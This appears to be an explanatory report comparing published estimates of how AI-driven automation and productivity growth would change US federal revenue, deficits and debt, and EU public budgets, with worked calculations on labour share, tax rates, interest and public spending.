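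Under monopoly pricing, most of the wages that firms stop paying become profit, which the government taxes at a lower rate than wages. If AI is cheap, businesses that use it undercut the others, prices fall, and there is little extra profit to tax. Price and Suresh conclude that the transition would hurt the budget as much as a recession, even if displaced workers found jobs with similar pay. If they did not find jobs, the government might also have to support their incomes.

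The table compares the combinations after any job search is over, using a rough calculation with the average rates above. The calculation is much simpler than RAND's simulation, and the results are not RAND's. It starts with a GDP of 100, of which labour receives 57 and capital 43, and federal revenue of 17. AI then takes over work that paid 5.7, a tenth of all labour income, and costs almost nothing to run.

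| Displaced workers | Price of AI | Change in output | Change in revenue, in dollars | Change in revenue, adjusted for prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find equally paid jobs | Monopoly | +5.7% | +3.3% | +3.3% |
| Find equally paid jobs | At cost | +5.7% | 0 | +5.7% |
| Find no jobs | Monopoly | 0 | −4.2% | −4.2% |
| Find no jobs | At cost | 0 | −7.5% | −1.9% |

In the first row, workers still earn 57 and the owners of AI earn an extra 5.7, on which the government collects 10%. In the third row, 5.7 of income moves from the 22% rate to the 10% rate. In the fourth row, nobody receives the 5.7, because customers pay that much less for the same goods.

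The last row shows the deflation that Price and Suresh warn about, in which revenue falls even though the economy produces as much as before. Lower prices also make the government's own purchases cheaper, which is why the adjusted loss is only 1.9%. But the government's existing debt is fixed in dollars, and Social Security payments do not fall with prices, so the burden would be somewhere between the two figures. Price and Suresh suggest using monetary or fiscal policy to keep total spending in the economy stable, but they are cautious because fiscal support could add to the debt.

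The losses are larger if the displaced workers are well paid. If the government had collected 35% of their pay instead of 22%, revenue in dollars would fall by 8.4% in the third row and 11.7% in the fourth. If AI replaced all workers and its owners kept all the income, all income would be taxed at the 10% rate and revenue would fall by about 42%.

Price and Suresh's estimate is mostly accounting. They convert lost wages into lost taxes and new profits into corporate receipts, keep the tax code unchanged, and assume a number of displaced workers. They also assume the answers to the two questions, whereas a general-equilibrium model would calculate both answers together because each affects the other. Cheap AI makes new jobs more likely because firms expand output, and wage spillovers reduce revenue even if everyone finds a job. Price and Suresh go beyond accounting in one respect, since they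 expect lost wages to reduce household spending and so hurt other businesses.

### The Yale estimate

Iselin and Nunn start from growth instead of displacement. In their rapid scenario, GDP grows by 3.3% a year and the labour share falls. Revenue in 2030 is $216 billion, or 3.3%, above CBO's baseline. If labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, the gain would be about $430 billion. In their slow scenario, revenue hardly changes.

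Their result depends on three things, which a simple formula helps to separate:

revenue = GDP × (labour share × average tax rate on labour + capital share × average tax rate on capital).

Growth raises the first term. If the economy would otherwise grow by about 2% a year, four years of 3.3% growth make GDP about 5% larger, and with fixed shares and tax rates revenue also rises by about 5%. The Yale gain with fixed shares is higher, at about 6.6%. One reason is that tax brackets rise only with inflation, so real income growth moves people into higher brackets. This effect is small. According to Dynan and colleagues, CBO estimated that an extra half point of TFP growth a year would raise revenue by only 0.14% of GDP after three decades. Another possible reason is that CBO's baseline growth is a little below 2%.

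The falling labour share then offsets about half of the gain, reducing revenue by $216 billion, or about 0.55% of GDP. At the average rates above, each percentage point of GDP that moves from labour to capital reduces federal revenue by about 0.12 points of GDP, so a fall of 4 to 5 points in the labour share would explain the loss. That is close to the 3.9-point fall in the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

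At the same rates, if GDP were 5% larger, revenue in dollars would fall only if the labour share fell by more than about 6.5 points. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share falls by 15 points but GDP is 32% larger, so revenue would rise by 17 to 18%. As a share of GDP, however, revenue would fall from 17% to about 15.1%, which matters if public spending grows with the economy.

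Inequality between workers changes the average tax rate on labour. Suppose AI moves $10,000 of pay from a worker in the 12% income tax bracket to one in the 37% bracket. Income tax rises by $2,500. But the second worker already earns more than the annual limit for the 12.4% Social Security tax, so the government loses $1,240 of that tax. Its net gain is $1,260, and it would lose the same amount if the pay moved the other way.

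Iselin and Nunn find that AI could raise revenue by making wages more unequal or reduce it by making them more equal. Economists disagree on which is more likely. Price and Suresh expect highly paid workers to lose their jobs, while Dynan and colleagues present four scenarios, in three of which the whole gain goes to the top fifth of the income distribution. They also cite research in which AI narrows pay gaps by helping less educated workers more. If a displaced software developer takes a job at half the salary, the government loses more than half of the developer's income tax, even though employment is unchanged.

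Growth compounds, so the gain would be larger after 2030. In an optimistic scenario from the magazine Reason (2026), new revenue reaches about $1 trillion a year by 2036. The article warns that tax revenue would grow more slowly if the gains went mostly to owners of capital.

### Why the two estimates differ

The first row of the table comes very close to the Yale estimate. Output is 5.7% higher, the labour share falls from 57% to 53.9%, and revenue rises by 3.3%. Revenue matches exactly partly by luck, because the tax rates are rough, but the same arithmetic can produce both a gain like Yale's and a loss like those RAND warns about.

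Revenue in dollars differs by 10.8 points between the first and last rows. New jobs for displaced workers account for 7.5 of these points, and profits from monopoly pricing account for the other 3.3. Re-employment and output growth are the same thing in this calculation, because the extra output is what displaced workers produce in their new jobs.

Output could also grow without re-employment if firms added enough capital. In the fourth scenario of Dynan and colleagues, TFP grows one percentage point a year faster than CBO projects, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the income gains go to owners of capital. Total labour income stays where it would have been, as in the first row, so revenue rises. Yale's rapid scenario therefore doesn't require everyone to find a job.

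The tax rate on capital also matters. If the new profits were taxed at the full 21% corporate rate and no other, the gain in the first row would be 7% instead of 3.3%, and the loss in the third would be 0.5% instead of 4.2%. A 21% rate would remove most of the loss under monopoly pricing, but it would make no difference if AI were cheap and there were no extra profits.

Harris and colleagues also find that growth affects projected deficits far more than anything else they vary. In their model, the shift to lower-taxed capital income is only one of five effects that could offset the gains from growth. Neither RAND nor Yale shows how much growth to expect, because RAND assumes the displacement and Yale assumes the growth rate.

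### The dispute over the labour share

ITIF argues that AI is unlikely to erode the tax base, because displaced workers will move to new occupations as they did after earlier waves of automation. It reports that the US labour share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, despite industrial machinery, computers and the internet. ITIF calculated that revenue would drop below its starting level of $4.7 trillion only if the labour share fell from 57% to about 52% in a single year, or to about 21% by the tenth year.

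The 21% arises because ITIF uses a 17% tax rate on labour, about the same as revenue's share of GDP. After ten years, growth since the start makes up about 36% of GDP. At that tax rate, revenue stays above its starting level as long as the labour share has fallen by less than about 36 percentage points, from 57% to 21%.

That growth rate, about 4.5% a year, includes inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the labour share would have to fall to about 36% by the tenth year for revenue to fall behind inflation, which is still a large fall. A bigger problem is that the starting level of revenue is the wrong baseline for a budget. If the labour share fell to 52% and stayed there, revenue would pass its starting level again within two years, but on ITIF's figures it would remain about 5% lower than if the share had not changed. ITIF's estimate is cautious in one respect, because it counts no extra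 tax on the profits that replace lost wages.

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (Tax Foundation), Muresianu reaches a similar conclusion using a different measure, the labour share of net income, which excludes depreciation and taxes on production. This share has been around 70% since 1940. Net income is closer to what the government taxes, since firms can deduct the cost of their equipment.

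Labour's share of GDP could fall further below its share of net income as firms buy more chips, which wear out or become obsolete quickly. Suppose labour receives 57 out of a GDP of 100 and 70% of net income, which is then about 81. If firms add 5 of output that only pays to replace worn-out chips, labour's share of GDP falls from 57% to 54%, but its share of net income stays at 70% and nobody loses any taxable income.

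Recent data are less reassuring. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. This figure probably comes from a different series from ITIF's, so comparing the two does not show a four-point fall since 2023. But depreciation is unlikely to explain all of the decline, because corporate profits also reached a record 14.9% of GDP.

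Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the labour share could fall below 50%. He attributes the fall so far mostly to a decade of ordinary automation, cost control and capital spending that largely predates AI. The record therefore weakens the claim that the labour share is stable, but it is not evidence of what AI will do to it. In the 1990s, too, a few large firms captured the first gains from new technology, and wages rose later as cheaper software spread to other companies.

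### Whether the tax base could disappear

Korinek and Lockwood consider a much larger change than ITIF does, in which AI can do almost all economically valuable work. They expect it to undermine tax systems in two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers and labour income shrinks, but people still buy most of what the economy produces. Governments can then tax consumption, which raises money from the owners of AI whenever they spend their profits.

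In the second stage, AI systems run companies themselves and put most of the surplus into more data centres and power plants. A company that earns $100 and spends $90 on new equipment leaves only $10 for people to consume, so a consumption tax collects little, as does a profit tax if the company can deduct the equipment. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) treats taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, like managing a fishery. Taking more now leaves a smaller stock of AI capital to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value the present over the future.

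Their evidence for the first stage is the decline in the labour share over recent decades and some disappointing job figures, which they say may or may not be related to AI. The second stage is hypothetical, and they use it to test how tax systems would cope. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though the company had no input into the analysis. Muresianu says technology that would force governments to rethink public finance is "science fiction" for now and a poor basis for tax reform.

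The analysts' recommendations for current policy differ less than their forecasts. Muresianu favours moving towards consumption taxes, as do Korinek and Lockwood, and all three, like ITIF, oppose taxing AI equipment today. Price and Suresh would raise more from corporate and excise taxes. ITIF objects that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment and research. That objection is weaker for equipment that firms can deduct in full, because a higher corporate rate then falls mainly on returns above the normal level, but Muresianu notes that firms still cannot deduct most long-lived assets this way.

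## Whether faster growth would reduce US federal debt

Yale estimates that rapid AI growth would add $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, which Axios points out is about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit projected for that year. Growth also affects debt through government spending, interest rates and the size of GDP. In the estimate by Dynan and colleagues, slower growth of spending relative to GDP accounts for about three quarters of the fall in debt.

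### AI in CBO's baseline

In February 2026 CBO projected that the deficit would rise from 5.8% of GDP in 2026 to 6.7% in 2036, and debt from 101% of GDP to 120%. Interest accounts for the whole increase in the deficit, rising from 3.2% of GDP to 4.6% while the primary deficit falls from 2.6% to 2.1%. By 2056 debt would reach 175% of GDP and the deficit 9.1%, according to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*.

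This was the first CBO baseline to include a productivity gain from AI. CBO forecasts long-run TFP growth from a weighted average of the past 25 years, then adds the effects of changes that differ significantly from anything in that period (Betz, 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). That average already includes the gains from computers and the internet, so CBO's addition of 0.1 percentage points a year for AI is on top of ordinary technical progress. According to *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out* (Bove, 2026), the addition makes output 1% higher by 2036 than it would be without AI. That is close to Acemoglu's estimate for GDP and lower than Arnon's.

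The assumption has little effect on the budget. Reason estimates that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would raise annual revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion in 2036. A tenth of that extra growth would raise roughly $0.4 trillion over the decade, compared with total deficits of $24.4 trillion over the same period in CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026).

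CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns of about $2.2 trillion in extra borrowing over ten years if the recent rise in labour productivity proves temporary. That is about five times the value of the AI assumption, so it must reflect a much larger productivity shortfall than the loss of AI's 0.1 points.

### Growth and interest rates

The ratio of debt to GDP changes each year by approximately

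primary deficit + (interest rate − growth rate of GDP) × debt ratio,

where the primary deficit is a share of GDP and growth includes inflation. In CBO's projection for 2036, interest of 4.6% of GDP on debt of 120% implies an average rate of about 3.8%. GDP also grows by about 3.8% a year, so the two roughly cancel and the ratio rises by about the size of the primary deficit.

If AI added half a percentage point to annual growth and interest rates stayed the same, a debt of 100% of GDP would fall by half a point of GDP a year relative to its path without the extra growth. But if interest rates also rose by half a point, this yearly gain would disappear once the government had refinanced its old bonds at the new rate.

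In CBO's calculations, interest rates rise by about as much as TFP growth does. The same rule holds for slower growth in an earlier edition of its scenarios, which the American Action Forum summarises. If TFP grew half a percentage point a year more slowly, interest rates would be half a point lower, but output in 2054 would be 14% lower and debt would reach 211% of GDP.

Faster growth would plausibly raise interest rates, because investments earn more in a fast-growing economy and households that expect to be richer have less reason to save, but the link is uncertain. Dynan and colleagues suggest that an AI boom could attract foreign money, which would hold rates down, or require continual investment in computers and power plants, which would push them up further.

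### Where the 39 points come from

Dynan and colleagues start from CBO's long-term projection and apply the percentage changes in GDP, revenue and most spending from CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2025). They estimate that an extra half percentage point of annual TFP growth would lower debt after three decades from 175% to 136% of GDP, which is still well above its present level.

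Of the 39-point reduction in debt as a share of GDP, 30 points come from non-interest spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Another 7 come from existing debt. Faster growth shrinks that debt relative to GDP by slightly more than higher interest rates add to it, because the government replaces old bonds gradually. Only 2 points come from revenue. If interest rates did not rise, debt would be a further 12 points lower, at about 124% of GDP.

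The 30 points depend on how each type of spending responds to faster growth.

| Spending | Response to faster growth in the calculation |
|---|---|
| Social Security pensions | Benefits of new retirees rise with wages, those of existing retirees only with prices |
| Medicare (health insurance for older people) | No change for ten years, then growth in line with GDP per person plus a fixed extra amount |
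| Medicaid and children's health insurance | Similar to Medicare, but fewer people are poor enough to qualify |
| Food assistance, veterans' benefits, health insurance subsidies and other benefits | No change |
| Defence, education, transport and other spending that Congress sets each year | Growth with inflation for ten years, then a five-year transition to growth with GDP |

Suppose AI makes wages grow half a percentage point a year faster for 20 years. Someone who retires at the end of that period receives a first pension about 10% higher than they would have without AI. Someone who retired at the beginning receives the same pension either way, although workers now earn about 10% more. Total Social Security spending rises, but by less than GDP.

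Medicare spending falls relative to GDP because GDP is 5% larger after ten years while spending is the same. After that the two grow together, so spending never makes up the difference. The rule for other benefits has a larger effect in proportion to their cost. These benefits cost 2.8% of GDP in 2036, according to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026). If they would otherwise still cost that much in 2056, a GDP 16% larger would reduce their cost to 2.4%.

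In its scenarios, CBO assumes that the spending Congress sets each year does not respond to growth, which would reduce it from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.0% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues consider this an implausible description of current policy. They let this spending grow with GDP after the first decade and a transition, which leaves it at 4.5%, so they estimate a smaller fall in debt than CBO's method would give.

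### Why the gain may be partly illusory

Under these rules, a richer country spends a smaller share of its income on schools, roads, defence and pensions. Dynan and colleagues doubt that most people would see this as continuing current policy. They call the fiscal gain "at least partly illusory" if Congress lets spending grow in line with GDP.

Their evidence is historical. Federal revenue and the non-defence spending that Congress sets each year have shown no trend as a share of GDP over the past six decades. Nor has spending on benefits other than Social Security and the major health programmes, or defence spending over the past three decades. Inflation-adjusted median personal income has risen by more than 50% in half a century, but the public has not become willing to accept higher taxes or lower benefits.

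If Congress restored all non-interest spending to the share of GDP that CBO now projects, the 39-point gain would shrink to about 9 points. If it also cut taxes to offset the rise in revenue, the gain would be about 7 points. This is an extreme case, because the historical pattern doesn't cover Social Security, Medicare or Medicaid, and Congress could let retirees' pensions lag behind wages, as the law already provides. People who think benefits should guarantee a minimum income, rather than a fixed position relative to workers, might accept that, especially since many retirees own shares that AI could make more valuable.

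Health spending could rise faster than assumed in the calculation. Dynan and colleagues note that health costs have historically grown faster than GDP, and that higher insurance costs have led Congress to increase subsidies.

Current law is an optimistic baseline for federal debt. *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026) projects that debt would reach 211% of GDP in 2056, instead of 175% under current law, if Congress extends the temporary parts of the 2025 tax law and maintains government services. That 36-point increase is almost as large as the reduction that an extra half a percentage point of TFP growth would bring.

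Bales (2026), in *The silent wager*, a study for the German development bank KfW, is more optimistic about revenue. In its simulations, progressive taxes make revenue grow faster than the economy, while spending depends mainly on the age of the population. The late 1990s offer some support for a strong revenue response. According to Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, the internet boom raised annual tax revenue by 2.2% of GDP, mainly through taxes on capital gains, but the increase faded within a decade. The fall in debt in Bales's simulations also requires spending to grow more slowly than the economy.

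### Unequal gains and lost jobs

Dynan and colleagues' other three scenarios change who receives the extra income and how many people work.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Fall in debt after 30 years, points of GDP | Debt in 2056, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | none | everyone, in proportion to income | 39 | 136 |
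| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | none | top fifth | 49 | 126 |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | top fifth | 49 | 126 |
| Capital takes all | 1 point | 6% | owners of capital in the top fifth | 49 | 126 |
| Same, but labour shares the gains | 1 point | 6% | top fifth, from labour and capital | 94 | 81 |

Inequality improves the budget because households in the top fifth pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. Poorer households' incomes do not rise, so they continue to qualify for Medicaid, which offsets some of the gain.

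The job-loss scenario has the same effect on debt because Dynan and colleagues assume that GDP is unchanged. About 3 million people are out of work at any time, but others make up for the lost output by working longer hours or becoming more productive. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that debt would fall by less if the lost work reduced GDP. They also leave out the cost of extra benefits for people without jobs.

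When capital takes all the gains, AI adds twice as much to TFP growth, but debt falls no further than in the two scenarios with unequal gains because of the assumed tax rate. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of the new capital income comes from investments that earn just enough to justify their cost, taxed at 10%, and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, taxed at about 28%. They lower the 19% average to 15% to allow for tax evasion. If labour shared the gains and the government taxed them at 25.9%, debt would fall by 94 points instead of 49. That 45-point difference is larger than the whole effect of the shared-gains scenario.

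### The Yale Budget Lab's debt scenarios

The Yale Budget Lab's estimates of May 2026 include the support for displaced workers that Dynan and colleagues leave out. Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, reports that the Lab assumed labour productivity growth of 2.5% a year, the median expectation of surveyed economists for 2025 to 2030, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* reports the results.

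| Scenario | Debt in 2035, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118 |
| AI surge, displaced workers receive $42,400 a year | 112 |
| AI surge, displaced workers receive $5,500 a year | 108 |
| AI surge, full employment | 100.3 |

The lower payment is what the government now spends per unemployed worker, and the higher one is what it spends per retiree. Angelo concludes that AI could reverse the rise in debt only if the government stopped supporting displaced workers. But support appears to be the smaller problem. Raising the payment by $36,900 adds about 4 points to debt, so a payment of $5,500 adds only about 0.6. Even with no support, debt would rise to about 107% of GDP. Most of the difference between 100.3% and 108% must therefore come from the loss of the output and taxes that the missing workers would have produced.

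Generous support would matter more in the scenario where capital takes all the gains. A 6% fall in employment is about 10 million people, and supporting them at $42,400 each would cost about $430 billion a year, or 1.4% of this year's GDP. If the cost built up steadily over 30 years and kept pace with the economy, it would add about 20 points to debt before interest, cancelling two fifths of the 49-point gain.

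### Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash's five offsets

Harris and colleagues estimate that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could reduce the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. They also describe this as a cut of about five percentage points, which fits CBO's projection of a 6.7% deficit in 2036 without the boom. The deficit that year would be $2.2 trillion smaller. According to *Elon Musk says AI is the only way* (Pringle, 2026), the government would then collect more than it spends on everything except interest.

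Harris and colleagues simulate an ordinary productivity boom, one that disrupts the labour market, one concentrated in health care, and a combination of all three. They identify five effects particular to AI that could take back half to two thirds of the saving:

- People live longer and draw Social Security and Medicare for more years. In a highly disruptive scenario there are 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036.
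- About 6 million people leave the workforce, and more of them need income support.
- Income moves from wages to capital, which the government taxes less.
- Investment in AI raises interest rates, which adds about $60 billion to annual interest costs by 2036.
- An arms race adds more than $350 billion to defence spending over ten years.

At Yale's figure of $42,400 per retiree, the extra retirees cost about $130 billion a year. Extra defence spending averages $35 billion a year, and added interest brings the total to about $225 billion, a tenth of the $2.2 trillion saving. If these figures come from the same scenario, most of the loss must come from the smaller workforce and lower-taxed capital income.

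The $60 billion interest offset looks small. On the debt that CBO projects for 2036, it corresponds to a rise in interest rates of only about 0.1 percentage points, while each full point would eventually cost around $550 billion a year. Harris and colleagues treat higher interest rates as a normal effect of any productivity boom, so the $2.2 trillion may already account for part of this cost. If it does not, the estimate of the remaining saving is probably too high.

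AI's effects on health care could raise or lower federal debt. AI could reduce administrative costs, which make up about a quarter of health spending, but longer lives and greater demand for treatment would increase spending. An earlier study, *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025), estimated that AI could raise annual deficits by up to 1.63% of GDP by 2044 or lower them by up to 0.82%, counting only its effects on programmes for older people.

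### Which assumptions explain the differences

The three main estimates cover different periods, and two are mainly of debt while the third is of deficits. A rough calculation from CBO's figures for 2036 makes them easier to compare. It assumes that revenue rises in proportion to GDP and that the dollar amount of debt stays fixed. The table shows the change in the deficit, in percentage points of GDP, under three assumptions about spending and interest.

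| GDP in 2036 compared with CBO's projection | Approximate extra growth a year | All spending unchanged in dollars | Non-interest spending keeps pace with GDP | Same, and interest rates rise as much as growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% larger | 0.5 points | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 10% larger | 1 point | −2.2 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| 25% larger | 2.3 points | −4.9 | −0.9 | +1.3 |

Harris and colleagues' estimate differs from the others mostly because of the size of its growth assumption. If spending did not respond and AI did not cut the cost of health programmes, a cut of nearly five points would require GDP to be 20 to 25% larger by 2036, after allowing for the interest saved by borrowing less. That is roughly two extra points of growth a year. Dynan and colleagues' shared-gains scenario assumes GDP is only 5% larger after ten years.

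Yale's assumption, an extra 0.7 points of productivity growth a year, lies between these. It would make GDP about 7% larger after ten years and cut the deficit by 1.6 points of GDP if spending did not respond. Gaudette and Moller (2026), in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, report the same cut for Yale's middle scenario, but only 0.8 points if fewer people work and those who lose work receive some support. Axios reports a larger cut under full employment, from 6.2% to 3.7% of GDP, which would require GDP to be about 11% larger.

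Gaudette and Moller's own estimate, for the think tank Third Way, assumes much slower growth. They combine Arnon's productivity path with CBO's published rules and find that debt would be $435 billion lower by 2035. They give the fall in the deficit as 0.3 points of GDP in their text and 0.1 in an endnote, both small.

All of these gains depend on spending growing more slowly than GDP. If spending grows as fast, even a 25% larger economy cuts the deficit by less than a percentage point, and higher interest rates can turn the gain into a loss.

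## Public services and the deficit in the European Union

In the US estimates, debt falls mainly because spending grows more slowly than GDP. European governments pay for health care and education largely out of taxes, so their budgets depend heavily on how those services respond to growth. In the benchmark scenario of Bastani and colleagues, where public services grow in line with demand, the EU's primary deficit rises by 0.87% of value added and output grows by 12%. If governments instead freeze services in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.54% and output grows by 14%.

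### The budget identity

The calculation starts from an accounting identity, with every term as a share of value added:

primary deficit = public services − (labour tax rate × labour share) − (capital tax rate × capital share) − (consumption tax rate × private consumption) + everything else.

"Everything else" covers pensions and other cash benefits, the remaining spending and the remaining taxes. Bastani and colleagues hold it constant as a share of value added, so pensions, for example, grow as fast as the economy. With tax rates also fixed, only two things can change the deficit:

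change in deficit = 1.196 × change in public services' share − 0.174 × change in labour share.

In the first part, the spending term, each extra point of value added spent on public services costs the government that point plus 0.196 points of lost consumption tax, because private consumption is a point smaller. In the second part, the tax-base term, each point of value added that moves from wages to capital costs governments 0.174 points, because they collect 37.0% of labour income but only 19.6% of capital income. The equivalent for US federal revenue was about 0.12 points.

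These are average rates for 2023, calculated as revenue divided by income. The European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026) gives a labour rate of 37.1% for 2024, so the labour rate used here is still current. The capital rate is more debatable because it includes taxes on property and wealth, which do not rise automatically when capital earns more. Without them, the rate is about 14.6%, and the benchmark deficit would rise by about 1.1% of value added instead of 0.87%.

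### Two sectors and one wage

The model divides the economy into public services (public administration, defence, education, health and social work), which produce 18.3% of value added, and a market sector, which produces the rest. Bastani and colleagues infer from capital's share of income in each sector that machines already do 54% of the tasks in the market sector and 22% in public services. Both sectors pay the same wage and can rent any amount of capital without changing its return.

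AI then lets machines take over another 5% of market tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks, each at a cost 20% below the worker's. The market-sector shift is about as large as the roughly 5-point fall in the labour share of companies worldwide between 1975 and 2012. Bastani and colleagues present this scenario as an illustration, not a forecast.

The 20% saving was chosen with Acemoglu's 27% in mind, although the experiments behind his figure tested AI that helps workers, not AI that replaces them. The choice has little effect on the deficit, which rises by 0.87% of value added with a 20% saving and by 0.92% with a 30% saving.

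Public services rely mostly on labour, so the 2.8% rise in wages makes them 1.5% more expensive relative to private goods, an example of Baumol's cost disease.

Bastani and colleagues then apply two rules for how governments respond. Under the first, governments provide the quantity of services that households would choose if they paid the full cost. Demand grows in proportion to income, and the substitution elasticity between public services and private consumption is 0.67, so services take a slightly larger share of spending as their relative cost rises. That elasticity is the midpoint of estimates for 17 European countries between 1970 and 2018. Under the second rule, governments provide the same number of school places, hospital treatments and hours of care as before.

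### The benchmark by hand

Readers can use the identity to check the 0.87% without solving the model. The market sector is 81.7% of the economy, and its labour share falls by 5 points. Public services are the other 18.3%, and their labour share falls by 2.5 points. The labour share of the whole economy therefore falls by 0.817 × 5 + 0.183 × 2.5, or 4.54 points. Multiplying this by 0.174 gives a tax-base term of 0.79.

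For the spending term, the share of public services rises by 0.183 × 0.817 × (1 − 0.67) × 1.5, or 0.07 points. Multiplying this by 1.196 gives 0.09. The two terms add up to 0.88. The published figure is slightly lower because the small shift towards public services, which employ more labour, reverses a little of the fall in the labour share.

Baumol's cost disease therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the increase. Almost all of the increase comes from the difference between the tax rates on labour and capital.

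The same result in money, for an economy that starts with value added of 100, shows how revenue can rise while the deficit widens.

| | Before AI | Services grow with demand | Services frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added, in units of private goods | 100 | 112.6 | 114.3 |
| Tax on labour | 19.2 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Tax on capital | 9.4 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Tax on consumption | 16.0 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| Cost of public services | 18.3 | 20.7 | 18.6 |
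| Left for everything else | 26.3 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| Cost of everything else, if it grows with the economy | 26.3 | 29.6 | 30.1 |

When services grow with demand, the government has 2.4 more left for everything else than before. But everything else costs 3.3 more, so the budget balance worsens by about 1.0, or 0.87% of the larger economy. If the government freezes services, the balance improves by 1.8.

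This calculation overstates consumption tax receipts because Bastani and colleagues apply the rate to everything the market sector produces, which is more than households buy. Actual EU receipts are closer to 12% of value added than 16%. Using a lower rate that matches them changes the 0.87% by only about 0.01 points and reduces the gain from frozen services to about 1.4%.

A 20% saving on 4.5% of tasks raises efficiency by only about 1%, and most of the 12% growth comes from a capital stock that is 23% larger. Total pay therefore rises by 2.8% while capital income rises by 23%, and tax receipts grow by less than 11%.

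Freezing services would be hard to sustain politically, since private consumption would be 17% higher while schools and hospitals did no more than before. Services could grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit, compared with 11.3% if they followed demand. Demand might grow faster than that, because the United States has spent a rising share of its income on health care as it has become richer.

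The benchmark increase of 0.87% of value added is about 0.79% of GDP. The European Commission projected in 2024 that population ageing would add 1.2% of GDP to public spending between 2022 and 2070, so the benchmark increase is about two thirds as large.

### Automating schools and hospitals

In the benchmark, automating public services faster slightly increases the deficit. The table shows the change in the deficit, as a percentage of value added, for different shares of public-service tasks automated, with the market sector's share held at 5%.

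| Public-service tasks automated | Spending term | Tax-base term | Total if services grow with demand | Total if services are frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.12 | +0.70 | +0.83 | −1.29 |
| 2.5% | +0.09 | +0.79 | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| 5% | +0.05 | +0.87 | +0.92 | −1.78 |

The market sector sets the wage, so automating a hospital laboratory doesn't change anyone's pay or the total wage bill. It makes the economy larger, but all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, and governments tax that income at a lower rate than wages. The cheaper services would save money if governments kept the quantity fixed. Under the demand rule, governments use the saving to provide more, so the quantity of services grows by 13.0%, compared with 9.7% without public automation.

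The deficit rises even if public services automate faster than the market sector. If machines take over 10% of public-service tasks and 5% of market tasks, the deficit rises by 1.01%.

AI that helps public employees without replacing them reduces the deficit under both rules. If it lets a teacher prepare lessons faster or a doctor reach a diagnosis sooner, services become cheaper and no income moves from labour to capital. Helping market-sector workers in the same way raises wages and therefore the cost of public services. The deficit then rises if services follow demand, even though no tax revenue is lost to a shift from labour to capital income. Whether AI assists or replaces nurses could matter more for the deficit than how quickly hospitals adopt it.

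### Foreign owners

All these results assume that EU residents own the added capital. At the model's gross return of 15.8%, that capital is worth about 70% of a year's value added. Many of the companies that sell AI are outside Europe, so Bastani and colleagues also consider the case where foreign investors finance all of the added capital.

If governments can tax capital income only when their own residents receive it, the deficit rises by 2.9% of value added under either rule. With services frozen, the capital stock grows by 27%, so foreigners own about 21% of it and receive about 11.4% of value added. The government loses its 19.6% capital tax on that income, or 2.2 points, and another 2.2 points of consumption tax because the owners spend the money elsewhere. In the identity, subtracting the earlier 1.54-point fall in the deficit from these losses gives a rise of about 2.9 points.

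The rule for services hardly matters in this case. Residents' income grows only through wages, so their demand for public services barely grows either.

If governments can tax the capital where firms use it, the deficit rises by only 0.8% when services follow demand and by 0.2% when they are frozen. Actual tax systems fall between this case and the worse one. Countries tax the profits companies earn locally, but multinationals can move profits to places with lower rates. Since 2024, EU rules have set a minimum effective rate of 15% for large multinational groups, which is below the 19.6% used in the calculation. When a European firm pays a subscription to a foreign AI company, the situation is closer to the worse case because the profit arises in the provider's country.

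### Scarce capital

If the capital stock cannot grow, real value added rises by only 0.6% and the wage falls by 9 to 10%. The deficit rises by 0.47% of value added when public services follow demand and falls by 0.34% of value added when they are frozen. Each of these deficit changes has the same sign as when capital can grow, but is smaller.

The tax-base term is almost the same as before, at 0.81 instead of 0.79, because the same number of tasks move to machines. The difference is in the spending term, where lower wages make public services 5.6% cheaper and so reduce the deficit by 0.34%. That saving comes from paying teachers and nurses less, and it would disappear if governments protected public pay.

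The calculation has no solution if machines take over 10% of market tasks. Capital would then become so expensive that machines cost as much as the workers they replaced, and firms would leave some of the tasks with people.

### Pensions and other cash benefits

The change most likely to reverse the main result is dropping the assumption that "everything else" grows with the economy. Cash benefits, most of which are counted in "everything else", cost EU governments 17.6% of value added in 2023. In a 12.6% larger economy, that share would fall by about 2.0 points if benefits rose only with prices, or about 1.5 points if they rose with wages. Either reduction exceeds the 0.87-point increase, so the deficit would fall even if services followed demand.

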